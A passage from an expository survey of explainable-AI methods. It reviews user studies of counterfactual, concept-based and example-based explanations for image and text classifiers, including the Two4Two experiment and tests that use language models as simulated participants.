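Here φ is the invertible part of the network, w is a list of weights, one for each feature, and b is a constant. To raise or lower the logit, Sixt and colleagues added a multiple α of the weights to the features. The new logit is

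wᵀ(z + αw) + b = f(x) + α · wᵀw

so the change in the logit is Δy = α · wᵀw. Running the network backwards from the new features gives the counterfactual image:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Suppose there are only two features, with weights 2 and 1. Then wᵀw = 2² + 1² = 5. Moving an image from a logit of −3 to 2 requires an α of 1, which raises the first feature by 2 and the second by 1. An α of 0.6 would move the image to the decision boundary.

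Many other methods make counterfactuals with a separate image generator, which may not match the classifier. An invertible network has an exact inverse, so each counterfactual image corresponds exactly to the altered features. The image may still not be simple, because moving along w changes every feature that has a nonzero weight, even a tiny one. This is the shortest straight-line route to a given change in the logit, like the shortest route to approval in the loan example.

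The concept display came from a layer about halfway through the network. This layer divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and produces a list of numbers h(p) for each position p. Matrix factorisation approximates all these lists as mixtures of the same ten patterns:

h(p) ≈ s₁(p) · v₁ + s₂(p) · v₂ + … + s₁₀(p) · v₁₀

Each pattern v is a concept, and its strength s(p) indicates where in the image it occurs. Sixt and colleagues kept the five concepts that correlated most with the logit. They showed each concept in two rows of images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

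These concepts were only weakly connected to the network's decisions. Their correlations with the logit ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so even the strongest accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in the logit (0.34² ≈ 0.12). The rows had no "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy" labels because, with correlations this weak, a "more Peeky" row would have contained some Stretchies.

Both explanations replaced the grid instead of adding to it. People in the concept group didn't have the sorted outputs that the grid group relied on, and people in the counterfactual group saw variations on ten animals instead of 50 separate examples. The experiment doesn't show whether either explanation would help someone who already has the grid.

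### Running the experiment

Sixt and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for both studies before collecting any data. They predicted that people would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, because counterfactuals show how attributes change for a single animal. They expected people to do worse with concepts, because highlighting can't separate attributes that occupy the same region.

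The researchers chose relevance judgements partly because participants in their pilot studies, when asked whether a model was fit for use, approved models they knew to be biased.

After more than ten pilots, they ran a validation study in which all 50 participants saw the grid. If everyone had found every bias with the grid, no other explanation could have done better. Of the 43 people whose answers they kept, 86 percent recognised that leg position was relevant, but only 49 percent recognised that colour was. In an earlier test of the larger grid by Schuessler and colleagues, 43 percent of 30 people noticed a colour bias.

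For the main study, Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online and randomly assigned 80 to each display. Participants had a degree and had never seen the animals. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their assigned display, and took comprehension tests. Anyone who failed a test twice had to leave the study. Participants wrote a short justification for each judgement and were paid a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer.

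Screening removed 145 people during the study, and Sixt and colleagues replaced them until they had 240 complete responses. Two researchers then read the written justifications and excluded another 48 people who had copied and pasted their answers or seriously misunderstood the task, leaving 192 participants.

After completing the study, 9 of the 80 people with the grid were excluded, compared with 18 of the 80 with counterfactuals and 21 of the 80 with concepts. If a confusing display caused some of their misunderstandings, excluding them made the explanations look better than they were.

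### Small differences overall, large differences by attribute

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The p-values compare counterfactuals with the grid.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Grid | Concepts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 | below 0.001 |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 | 0.033 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 | 1 |
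| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 | 0.033 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 | 1 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 | 0.441 |

People with counterfactuals answered an average of 4.2 out of five questions correctly, and people with the grid answered 4.0. This gap is small, half the 7.4-percentage-point difference between two groups that both saw the grid. Those groups averaged 80.8 percent in the main study and 73.4 percent in the validation study.

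The 3.7-point gap is also small compared with the possible effect of the exclusions. Nobody knows how the people excluded after completing the study scored, but if they had all been guessing, with an accuracy of 50 percent, keeping them would have brought the averages to 76.7 percent for counterfactuals and 77.3 percent for the grid.

The two groups had similar average scores but did well on different attributes. Counterfactuals helped people recognise leg position and colour, but made them more likely to call the background relevant. The counterfactual group averaged 90.9 percent on the three relevant attributes and 75.0 percent on the two irrelevant ones, compared with 79.4 and 83.1 percent for the grid group. A test with more irrelevant attributes would probably have favoured the grid, and one that asked only about real biases would have favoured counterfactuals. An auditor more worried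 about missing a bias than raising a false alarm might therefore prefer counterfactuals.

The comparisons by attribute deserve more caution than the overall one, because Sixt and colleagues did not preregister them. They did correct the p-values to account for the eight tests. The result for leg position is very unlikely to be due to chance, but those for colour and background are only moderately strong.

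The result for colour is plausible, though, given how the two displays work. In the grid, people had to spot a tendency among animals that also differed in every other way. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, so a few blue Stretchies convinced them that colour didn't matter. Most people who reasoned like this missed the colour bias with either display. In a row of counterfactuals, the same animal gradually changes colour as the logit changes, so people see fewer exceptions.

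### Why counterfactuals made the background look relevant

The background errors came from real but tiny changes in the generated images. To measure these changes, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network on an unbiased version of the dataset to predict an image's attributes. They applied it to sequences of counterfactuals that covered almost the whole range of logits. Within a sequence, the highest and lowest values differed on average by 0.662 for leg position, 0.624 for shape, 0.440 for colour and 0.045 for the background.

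In their justifications, 29 participants wrote that the background stayed the same, while 21 noticed that it changed slightly. Nine of those 21 dismissed the change as too subtle to matter, but the other 12 concluded that the background was relevant. About 13 people in the group got the question wrong, so this misreading can account for nearly all of the errors.

The size of a stray change doesn't fully explain whether it misleads people. One of the rotation angles changed by 0.186, more than the background did, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. Yet people with counterfactuals judged posture about as accurately as people with the grid. In his dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, Schüßler points out that the background takes up a large part of the image. A faint change over a large area may be easier to notice than a slight turn of the animal.

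He also argues that the stray changes reflect the model itself, because every feature affects its output at least a little. If so, the images were accurate and people drew the wrong conclusion from them, because the display didn't show how large a change had to be to matter. A number next to each attribute might have helped, but this would require a list of the attributes and a way to measure them, which is easy for invented animals and much harder for photographs.

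### How concepts misled people

People who saw concepts scored 32.2 percent on average, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Always answering "relevant" would have scored 60 percent, because three of the five attributes were relevant, and always answering "irrelevant" would have scored 40 percent. The concept display must therefore have given many people false beliefs about the network.

Since there were only two possible answers, the accuracy figures also reveal what people chose:

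| Attribute | Called relevant by the concept group (%) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 81.4 | Irrelevant |
| Posture | 67.8 | Irrelevant |
| Leg position | 45.8 | Relevant |
| Animal colour | 32.2 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 32.2 | Relevant |

This is almost the reverse of the truth. A general tendency to agree or disagree can't explain it, because the group answered "relevant" about half the time. Everyone had watched a video introducing the two animals, which differ by definition in the position of their legs. Yet most people with concepts said leg position wasn't relevant, while 86 percent of the grid group said it was.

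The written answers explain part of this. Many people expected the display to highlight a relevant attribute completely and consistently. One participant rejected leg position because "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", when they expected a relevant leg position to highlight only the legs and part of the spine. That is a reasonable reading, but the concepts came from an 8 × 8 grid, and nothing in the factorisation ensures that a pattern matches an attribute people have a word for.

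The high figure for the background is harder to explain. Another participant observed that some rows highlighted the animal but not the background, which should have made the background seem irrelevant. Perhaps the coarse highlighting extended past the animals' edges often enough to make the background seem relevant, but the published comments aren't enough to tell.

The result applies to five automatically discovered concepts from one layer of one network, all weakly correlated with the output. Better concepts might do less damage. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared a different kind of concept explanation with example images and also found no benefit over examples, so Schüßler regards it as a partial replication.

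### What the grid can't show

A grid shows which attributes correlate with the network's output, but an attribute can correlate with the output without the network using it. If another network relied only on the legs, the Stretchies it was most certain about would still mostly have rounded blocks, because clear Stretchies have rounded blocks in the data. Its grid would look much like the one in the experiment, and people would wrongly conclude that shape was relevant.

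Participants in the study by Sixt and colleagues could not lose marks this way, because every attribute linked to the class also counted as relevant to the network. They could get all five answers right just by reporting what correlated with the output. The results hint at this problem. The network relied more on colour than on shape, but shape was easier to see in the data, and 93 percent of the grid group found it while only 59 percent found colour.

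Counterfactuals should avoid this problem, since they come from the network itself. But the counterfactual images changed shape almost as much as leg position, and more than colour. Changing the shape alone altered the class less than a tenth as often as changing the legs did, so someone who judged importance by the size of the visible change would overestimate the importance of shape. A yes-or-no question can't reveal this error. A fairer test of both displays would include an attribute that correlates with the class but that the network has been shown to ignore.

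The questions also made the task easier by naming the five attributes. A person checking a real classifier has to think of the possible biases first, and photographs have far more attributes than Two4Two's animals. It is unclear which display would do better without this help. Rows of counterfactuals might help viewers notice something they hadn't considered, while the grid may work best for people who already know what to look for.

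Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on Two4Two would probably also fail on natural images with overlapping attributes. This seems reasonable for concepts. But a method that works on Two4Two could still fail on natural images, so the grid's success with simple animals isn't strong evidence that 50 photographs would be enough to understand a model trained on photographs.

### Attempts to do better

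Sixt and colleagues released their images, videos and questionnaires and invited others to outperform the grid of examples. No later experiment with human participants appears to have used Two4Two. Related work has continued on improving counterfactual images and on new comparisons with other kinds of material.

Schüßler describes a 2022 experiment by Mertes and colleagues, in which 118 people predicted whether a model would label a chest X-ray as pneumonia. One group had a slider that gradually turned the X-ray into its counterfactual, and the other groups saw heatmaps made with LIME or LRP. People with the slider predicted the model's labels significantly better. But the experiment compared counterfactuals only with heatmaps, which often help little with images, and had no group that saw the stronger baseline of example X-rays with the model's outputs.

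In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) address the stray changes. They argue that changing few attributes matters more than making the smallest possible change. For a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", they would rather change the mouth clearly than make several faint, unrelated changes. Their method resets parts of the image to the original while it searches for a counterfactual. It also prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones, so that viewers see several separate reasons for a prediction.

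This approach works best when the attributes are in different places, so it would have trouble with colour and shape in Two4Two, which share the same pixels. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) address this limitation in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They point out that moving straight across a classifier's decision boundary, as Sixt and colleagues did, changes several attributes at once. For a classifier that detects blond hair, it might change hair colour, make-up and apparent gender together. Their method breaks the network's features down into separate directions and moves along one at a time, so one image might change only the hair and another only the make-up.

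A method like this could remove the background changes that misled 12 people in the counterfactual group. It could also create a new difficulty, since people would have to combine what they learn from several images to understand the model. The benchmarks in both papers measure properties such as how varied the counterfactuals are and how well they help to repair a classifier, but not whether a person would answer more relevance questions correctly with these counterfactuals than with the grid.

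*Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) proposes showing people what doesn't matter through "alterfactual" explanations, which change only irrelevant features and leave the prediction unchanged. For Two4Two, an alterfactual might show the same Peeky against a red background and a blue one, with the same output for both. This targets the mistake that counterfactuals encouraged. The paper's hypothesis is that alterfactuals help people identify irrelevant features, while counterfactuals help them identify relevant ones.

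Software may also take over part of the task. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that edits one aspect of an image and checks how a classifier's score changes. Sixt and colleagues established the correct answers for Two4Two in a similar way, but the agent doesn't need a program that controls every attribute. Edits to photographs are less precise, since changing a background may also affect the lighting on the animal, but they could still give experimenters an approximate set of correct answers.

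*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) reports that generated counterfactual images taught people to distinguish similar classes, such as lookalike butterflies, significantly better than traditional approaches did. Participants were learning about the butterflies rather than a model, so the result doesn't measure objective understanding. But it suggests that seeing an image change from one class to the other can make subtle differences easier to learn, which fits the counterfactual group's advantage on colour.

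Testing a newer method directly against the grid would not be very expensive. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one explanation with their baseline would cost about £1,400.

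## Concept explanations

The Two4Two experiment tested only one kind of concept explanation. Some other methods let a person choose the concept, and some describe concepts in words instead of pictures. All these methods find a pattern in the network's activations or outputs, measure how it relates to the output, and present it to a reader. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the reader with a false belief about the model.

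### Testing a concept of the user's choice

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose someone wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. They collect photos of striped things and random photos, run both sets through the network, and record the activations h(x) at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and points towards the side with the striped photos.

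Let g be the part of the network after this layer, so that the logit for "zebra" is g(h(x)). The effect of the concept on one photo is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

For example, if a layer has only two activations, v could be (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that for one zebra photo, increasing the first activation raises the logit at a rate of 3, and increasing the second lowers it at a rate of 1. Then S(x) = 3 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.8 = 1.0, so making the activations more "striped" raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 out of 100 photos, the score is 0.8.

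Unlike a heatmap, which covers one photo, this score describes a whole class. But it counts only whether stripes have a positive effect on each photo, so it would be 0.8 whether that effect was large or tiny for those 80 photos. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that stripes account for 80 percent of the decision.

Even a random set of photos produces some direction. The TCAV procedure therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes meaningless directions, but a stable direction can still mix several attributes. When TCAV's developers used a vector made from photos of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties that CEOs wear. A high "CEO" score for a class could then mean only that the network responds to formal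 clothing.

### The same word, a different direction

The direction also depends on where the example pictures come from. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* compared vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", made from two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. Both versions detected the concepts reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between them was only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Moving the activations towards one version of "box" barely moves them towards the other, so the two could give different TCAV scores for the same network.

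Labels for individual neurons were unstable too. NetDissect names a neuron after the labelled concept that activates it most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names depending on whether the concepts came from ADE20k or Pascal. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

A simpler kind of concept explanation fits a weighted sum of labelled objects to the network's outputs, without using the network's internals. One explanation of the prediction "bedroom" had 37 objects, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. These weights describe correlations, so a reader shouldn't conclude that the network uses sky to identify a bedroom.

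A network that identifies a bedroom doesn't necessarily recognise the bed first. *Overlooked factors* trained simple classifiers on a network's features to detect both scenes and the concepts used to explain them. The median normalised average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, higher than all five concepts in its explanation: toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. The network may therefore not be using these objects as an intermediate step, though this evidence isn't conclusive, because several unreliable clues can together give a reliable answer.

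### Letting the network supply the concepts

Automatic methods don't need anyone to choose concepts in advance. An early one, ACE, cuts images into patches and groups the patches that produce similar activations. Most later methods factorise the activations into a limited number of directions, as in the Two4Two experiment. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, compared five ways to do this for networks that classify text:

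- Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) pack as much information as possible into a few directions.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent directions.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows concepts to be added together but never subtracted.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reproduce the activations while using only a few of its internal units at a time. Each unit is a concept.

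A concept's importance for the prediction on one text is u, the amount of the concept in that text, multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with u. A concept with an amount of 2 and a rate of 0.4 has an importance of 0.8. This is much like a local contribution in the loan model, with concepts in place of income and debt.

A reader can know a concept's importance score without knowing what the concept is. Poché and colleagues described each concept by the five words that activate it most. In a classifier that guesses occupations from short biographies, one concept had the words "nurses", "nurse", "nursing", "emergency" and "obstetrics", which is easy to interpret. Another had "paris", "mit", "france" and "vincent". A reader could take this concept to be places, universities or first names, and the importance score would be equally convincing whichever they chose.

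### How many concepts people can handle

People have to recognise a concept in a new input before they can use it, even if the concept has a clear name. *Overlooked factors* tested this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw ten photos and tried to identify which of four scene classes a network had predicted. Three groups received explanations that were weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they saw in each photo, and the interface calculated the score for each class. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead.

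| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

All groups scored well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but concepts had little or no advantage over examples. With roughly 30 people per group and standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

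The accuracy figures for concepts measure how well people recognised objects, not what they had learned about the network. The researchers used the boxes each person ticked to calculate a score for each class, then took the class with the highest score as that person's answer. They included only photos for which the correct ticks would lead to the network's actual prediction, so someone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100 percent without understanding the network at all. A single mistake can matter a lot. In the bedroom explanation, overlooking the bed lowers the score by 4.2, more than the next two weights combined.

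Participants then chose how many concepts they would want, knowing that longer explanations matched the network's predictions more often. 82 percent preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent wanted 64. The paper derives an upper limit of 32 concepts from these preferences and the falling recognition rates.

Later papers treat this limit as a fact about human ability. *UFO* (2023), which introduces a way to make concept explanations easier to understand, cites it when restricting explanations to 16 concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) adds that people were most accurate with eight. But accuracy with eight concepts was only 1.2 points higher than with 32, and nobody did the prediction task with 64. The experiment gives good evidence that long lists are slow to use and unpopular, and that people overlook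 more of the concepts on them, but it doesn't show that understanding drops sharply at any particular number.

### Describing a voice

Concepts look more useful in an experiment on sound, where a heatmap is especially hard to read. Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, trained a network to recognise eight emotions in recordings of actors reading neutral sentences, such as "kids are talking by the door". The network could explain its predictions in three ways:

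- A heatmap highlighted the important moments in the recording.
- Counterfactual clips let people hear the same actor say the same words with a different emotion.
- Cues compared the recording with such a clip on six properties, including loudness, shrillness and speaking rate. Each cue was "lower", "similar" or "higher".

The cues are a kind of concept explanation, since they describe a sound in terms people already use. The clips were real recordings, so people heard something close to an example-based explanation. Zhang and Lim had tried to generate counterfactuals, but a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7 percent of them.

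After exclusions, the main experiment had 161 participants in five groups. They practised on eight recordings and then judged 16 more without seeing the network's prediction. For each recording, they divided their confidence among the eight emotions. The table compares each group's confidence in the correct emotion with that of the group without explanations. Zhang and Lim made many comparisons, so they called a result significant only if p was below 0.005.

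| Explanation | Result compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | No improvement |
| Clips | Higher, but not significant (p = 0.016) |
| Clips and cues | Significantly higher (p = 0.0007) |
| Heatmap, clips and cues | No improvement |

Clips and cues together were one of the few explanations in these experiments that clearly helped. One participant reported a "better sense of the speaker's pitch, loudness", and another used the cues to decide which vocal qualities to listen for. It is less certain that the cues added anything to the clips, because the reported p-values compare each group only with the group that had no explanation. No group had the cues alone, so their separate effect is unknown.

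In interviews with 14 other people, some preferred the clips because they could compare voices by ear without having to describe the difference. One said the cue pattern was "too abstract to use for comparison".

Surprisingly, the combination that worked no longer helped when a heatmap was added. The heatmap should complement the cues, since it shows where to listen and the cues describe what to listen for. But the interface had one set of cues for the whole recording, so people couldn't tell which cue went with which highlight. Zhang and Lim suggest attaching separate cues to each highlighted moment. They also suspect information overload, because participants described the parts separately and never explained how they combined them.

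The experiment is limited in an important way as a test of objective understanding, because Zhang and Lim used only recordings that the network had classified correctly. The network's answer was therefore always the actor's intended emotion, and a participant could do well by recognising emotions and ignoring the network. The analysis accounted for how well people recognised emotions unaided, but clips and cues may still have helped them hear the emotion better without teaching them anything about the network. The explanations also stayed visible during the test, so people didn't have to remember anything from practice.

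### Language models in place of people

Using human participants to compare many concept methods would be very expensive, so Poché and colleagues had a language model predict the classifier's outputs instead. GPT-5-mini did much the same in the experiment on feature importance in words. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They ran more than 20,000 combinations of dataset, classifier, concept method and prompt for about seven dollars.

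The simulator first read a description of the task and, in most conditions, a list of the concepts that mattered for each class. In some conditions, it then saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicted the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations, a task called forward simulation. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40 texts.

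Poché and colleagues included two especially useful controls. In one, the simulator received the same prompt without an explanation. In the other, each of the network's neurons counted as a concept, without factorisation. They also ran a version with anonymous labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", because the simulator could otherwise classify a biography from its own knowledge and ignore the concepts.

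NMF ranked first overall, followed by sparse autoencoders and ICA. All three beat both controls, while PCA and SVD ranked below having no explanation. NMF also ranked first with two larger simulators from Google's Gemini family, although with these simulators single neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoders. Lists of the five most activating words worked better than labels that another language model proposed.

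These ranks reflect how often one method beat another, not by how much. Explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it saw the real class names, and clearly improved it only when the labels were anonymous. Showing the concepts behind individual predictions gave no further gain once the simulator had the list of concepts for each class.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

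In September 2026, some of the same researchers published a critique of their own method, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the experiment with newer simulators and more datasets, and added feature importance and written justifications. The broad ranking of concept methods held up. With real class names, concepts and feature importance produced statistically significant but small gains for the main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. Two other simulators showed a similar pattern, but a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite.

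The researchers suspected that the simulators were mostly solving the classification task themselves. The best evidence is that simulators still predicted more than 70 percent of the classifier's outputs on several datasets when their prompt contained only the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's predictions.

The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score only 50 percent. To reach 70 percent, a simulator must also match at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors (20 of the remaining 50 points). The simulator had no information about those errors, so the two models must have made many of the same mistakes. For example, both could mistake a surgeon's biography for a physician's if it reads like one. Balancing correct and incorrect predictions, as Hase and Bansal also did with human participants, therefore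 doesn't fully separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the task.

The content of the concepts also made surprisingly little difference. In a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, a sparse autoencoder linked "dentist" to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD gave only a concept that counted against "dentist", with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". The simulator's average score was 71.2 percent with either explanation. Explicitly instructing the simulator to imitate the classifier, even when its own answer differed, generally lowered its scores.

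Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This is consistent with simulators relying on their own knowledge when a task is easy, but it doesn't prove that they ignore explanations, which may instead have contained little that was new to them.

Anonymous labels prevent this shortcut but allow another, which is to work out what each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately useless explanation in which each concept is just the name of a class, and with anonymous labels it outperformed every real concept method. It shows that Class_0 means "surgeon", but not how the classifier distinguishes surgeons from physicians.

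Real concepts can leak the same information. In the original experiment, one concept for the biography classifier consisted of "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". Anyone who sees those words next to an anonymous label can work out what the label stands for. Some of NMF's advantage may therefore come from finding concepts that closely match the classes. Masking the class names in the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms would still reveal them.

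Poché and colleagues recommend including this useless explanation as a control in any test with anonymous labels, so that a method has to beat it. They also recommend using more of the classifier's errors, several simulators, and unfamiliar or difficult tasks. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger language models might make better use of explanations.

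### How much this says about people

The 2025 paper cites earlier work in which language models and people tended to favour similar explanations, but acknowledges there is no proof that people would rank these concept methods the same way. There is good reason to doubt it, because the people in these experiments overlooked objects in photos, misread highlighting and struggled to combine several displays. A language model that receives a short list of words in its prompt has none of these difficulties, so an explanation that helps the model could easily fail to help a person.

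A null result is also hard to generalise. If a simulator can already recognise a dentist's biography, a good explanation may not change its answers, but it might still help a person who knows less about the task or is trying harder to learn about the classifier.

The shortcut itself probably carries over to people. Invented material, such as Two4Two's animals, avoids most of this problem for people, and would also do so for a language model that had never encountered the material.

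For now, simulators seem most useful for deciding which explanations to test on people. The low ranks of PCA and SVD are a reason to leave them out of an expensive human study, but NMF's first place doesn't show that people would understand a model better with it. Researchers could test directly how far the rankings agree by giving people and language models the same prompts, including those with the useless explanation.

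## Example-based explanations: neighbours, prototypes and typical images

Like the image-grid baseline in the Two4Two experiment, an example-based explanation shows real cases, but an algorithm chooses them for their connection to a particular prediction, class or part of the network. People can reach quite different conclusions depending on how the cases are chosen.

### Choosing neighbours and prototypes

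A nearest neighbour is the past case closest to the input. The refused loan applicant has an income of 4, a debt of 4 (both in tens of thousands) and two years in the job. Suppose her nearest neighbour in the lender's files had the same income and debt but three years in the job. That person's score was 2.0 − 3.2 + 0.9 = −0.3, so the lender refused them too.

This supports a guess that the lender refuses people like these two, but it doesn't show which feature matters. A lender that looked only at debt, or only at income, could have refused them both. The neighbour also doesn't show how far the guess extends. Someone with one more year in the job, (4, 4, 4), scores exactly 0 and gets the loan.

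A past case with the opposite outcome can be more informative. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes how early counterfactual methods searched the data for the "nearest unlike neighbour", the closest real case with a different output. If the lender's files contain an applicant with (4, 3, 2) who scored 0.2 and got the loan, the comparison isolates debt. But if the nearest approved case is (5, 3, 2), both income and debt differ, and the rejected applicant can't tell which one changed the outcome.

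Pixel distances are a poor guide to how similar two photographs are, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes almost every pixel. Researchers usually compare activations from a late layer of the network instead. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes a method that multiplies each activation by its weight for the predicted class before measuring distance. Suppose a layer has two activations, with weights of 2 and 0. Two images with activations (3, 1) and (3, 5) are 4 apart, but after the multiplication both become (6, 0). The distance is then zero because the images differ only in the second activation, which doesn't affect the score for that class.

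Ford and Keane construct a prototype by taking the median of each pixel over all training images in the class, which produces a composite and not a real case. Delaney and colleagues use MMD-critic, which selects real cases. If k(a, b) is the similarity of two cases, it looks for prototypes p that make this quantity small:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 · mean k(x, p) + mean k(p, p′)

Here x and x′ range over the data, so the first term is fixed. The second term favours prototypes that resemble many cases, and the third favours prototypes that differ from each other. Together these two terms produce a small set that covers the main kinds of case in the data.

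For the lender, a typical refused applicant might be (4, 5, 1), with a score of −1.7, and a typical approved one might be the average applicant, (5, 3, 4), with a score of 1.3. These cases show what clear decisions look like, but not where the boundary between refusal and approval lies.

### Images that activate one unit

Examples can also show what a single unit in a network responds to. In the experiments below, a unit is one channel of a convolutional network. To find its typical images, researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest average activation in that channel.

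The main alternative, feature visualisation, creates an image by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a unit's activation. The result looks noisy without further constraints, so developers add some to make it look more natural. Supporters expected these images to isolate what activates the unit, which is harder with photographs because a picture of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of its face.

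In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared photographs with synthetic images as explanations in two laboratory experiments, with 10 and 23 participants. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to choose the strongly activating one. They could consult reference images for the same unit, which were either photographs or synthetic images. This task is forward simulation, so it measures objective understanding, though of a single unit and not of the network's final decisions.

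The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50:

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 |
| One strong, second experiment | 73 ± 4 | 65 ± 5 |

Without reference images, people performed close to chance, so both synthetic images and photographs helped. Photographs helped more, although Borowski and colleagues had included them only as a baseline, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay people, and photographs still helped more for units chosen for their especially clear synthetic images.

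One objection is that the test images were also photographs, which may have favoured photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly need to know how networks respond to natural images. That's reasonable, but participants could also have succeeded by matching similar-looking pictures, without being able to name the feature that activated the unit. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right answer.

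### Harder questions about the same units

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task in which matching was less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants were asked which copy activated the unit more, which is a form of counterfactual simulation.

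The researchers recruited 323 people online. Accuracy was 60 percent without reference images and between 66 and 68 percent with any of the four types tested: photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except around the most important part. None of the four was significantly better than the others. A participant who always chose the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored about 63 percent, so the reference images improved only slightly on that simple rule. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the participants.

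The large advantage of photographs had disappeared, probably because people can recognise the kind of picture that activates a unit without knowing which part of it is responsible, much as the loan applicant can see that similar people get refused without knowing why. But this can't be the only reason, because the blurred photographs showed which part mattered and didn't help more. Some questions may also have been too hard for any reference image to help, since the two patches sometimes had similar effects on the unit. People tended to do better when the effects differed more.

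*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80 percent accurate with photographs as references, and newer or larger networks were no easier to understand than the one from the 2020 experiment. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did in every network where the researchers compared the two.

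They then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than nearly all others, so people had learned to recognise only the most extreme cases. This seriously limits how well the reference images can help people understand what a unit does on ordinary images.

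### Judging whether a label is right

In many experiments with nearest neighbours, people see the model's prediction and judge whether it is correct, rather than predicting what the model will output. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used this design with 320 lay people. About half judged labels for a wide range of objects from the ImageNet collection, and the rest judged labels for dog breeds. This design measures accuracy at the task, because the correct answer depends on what is in the photograph.

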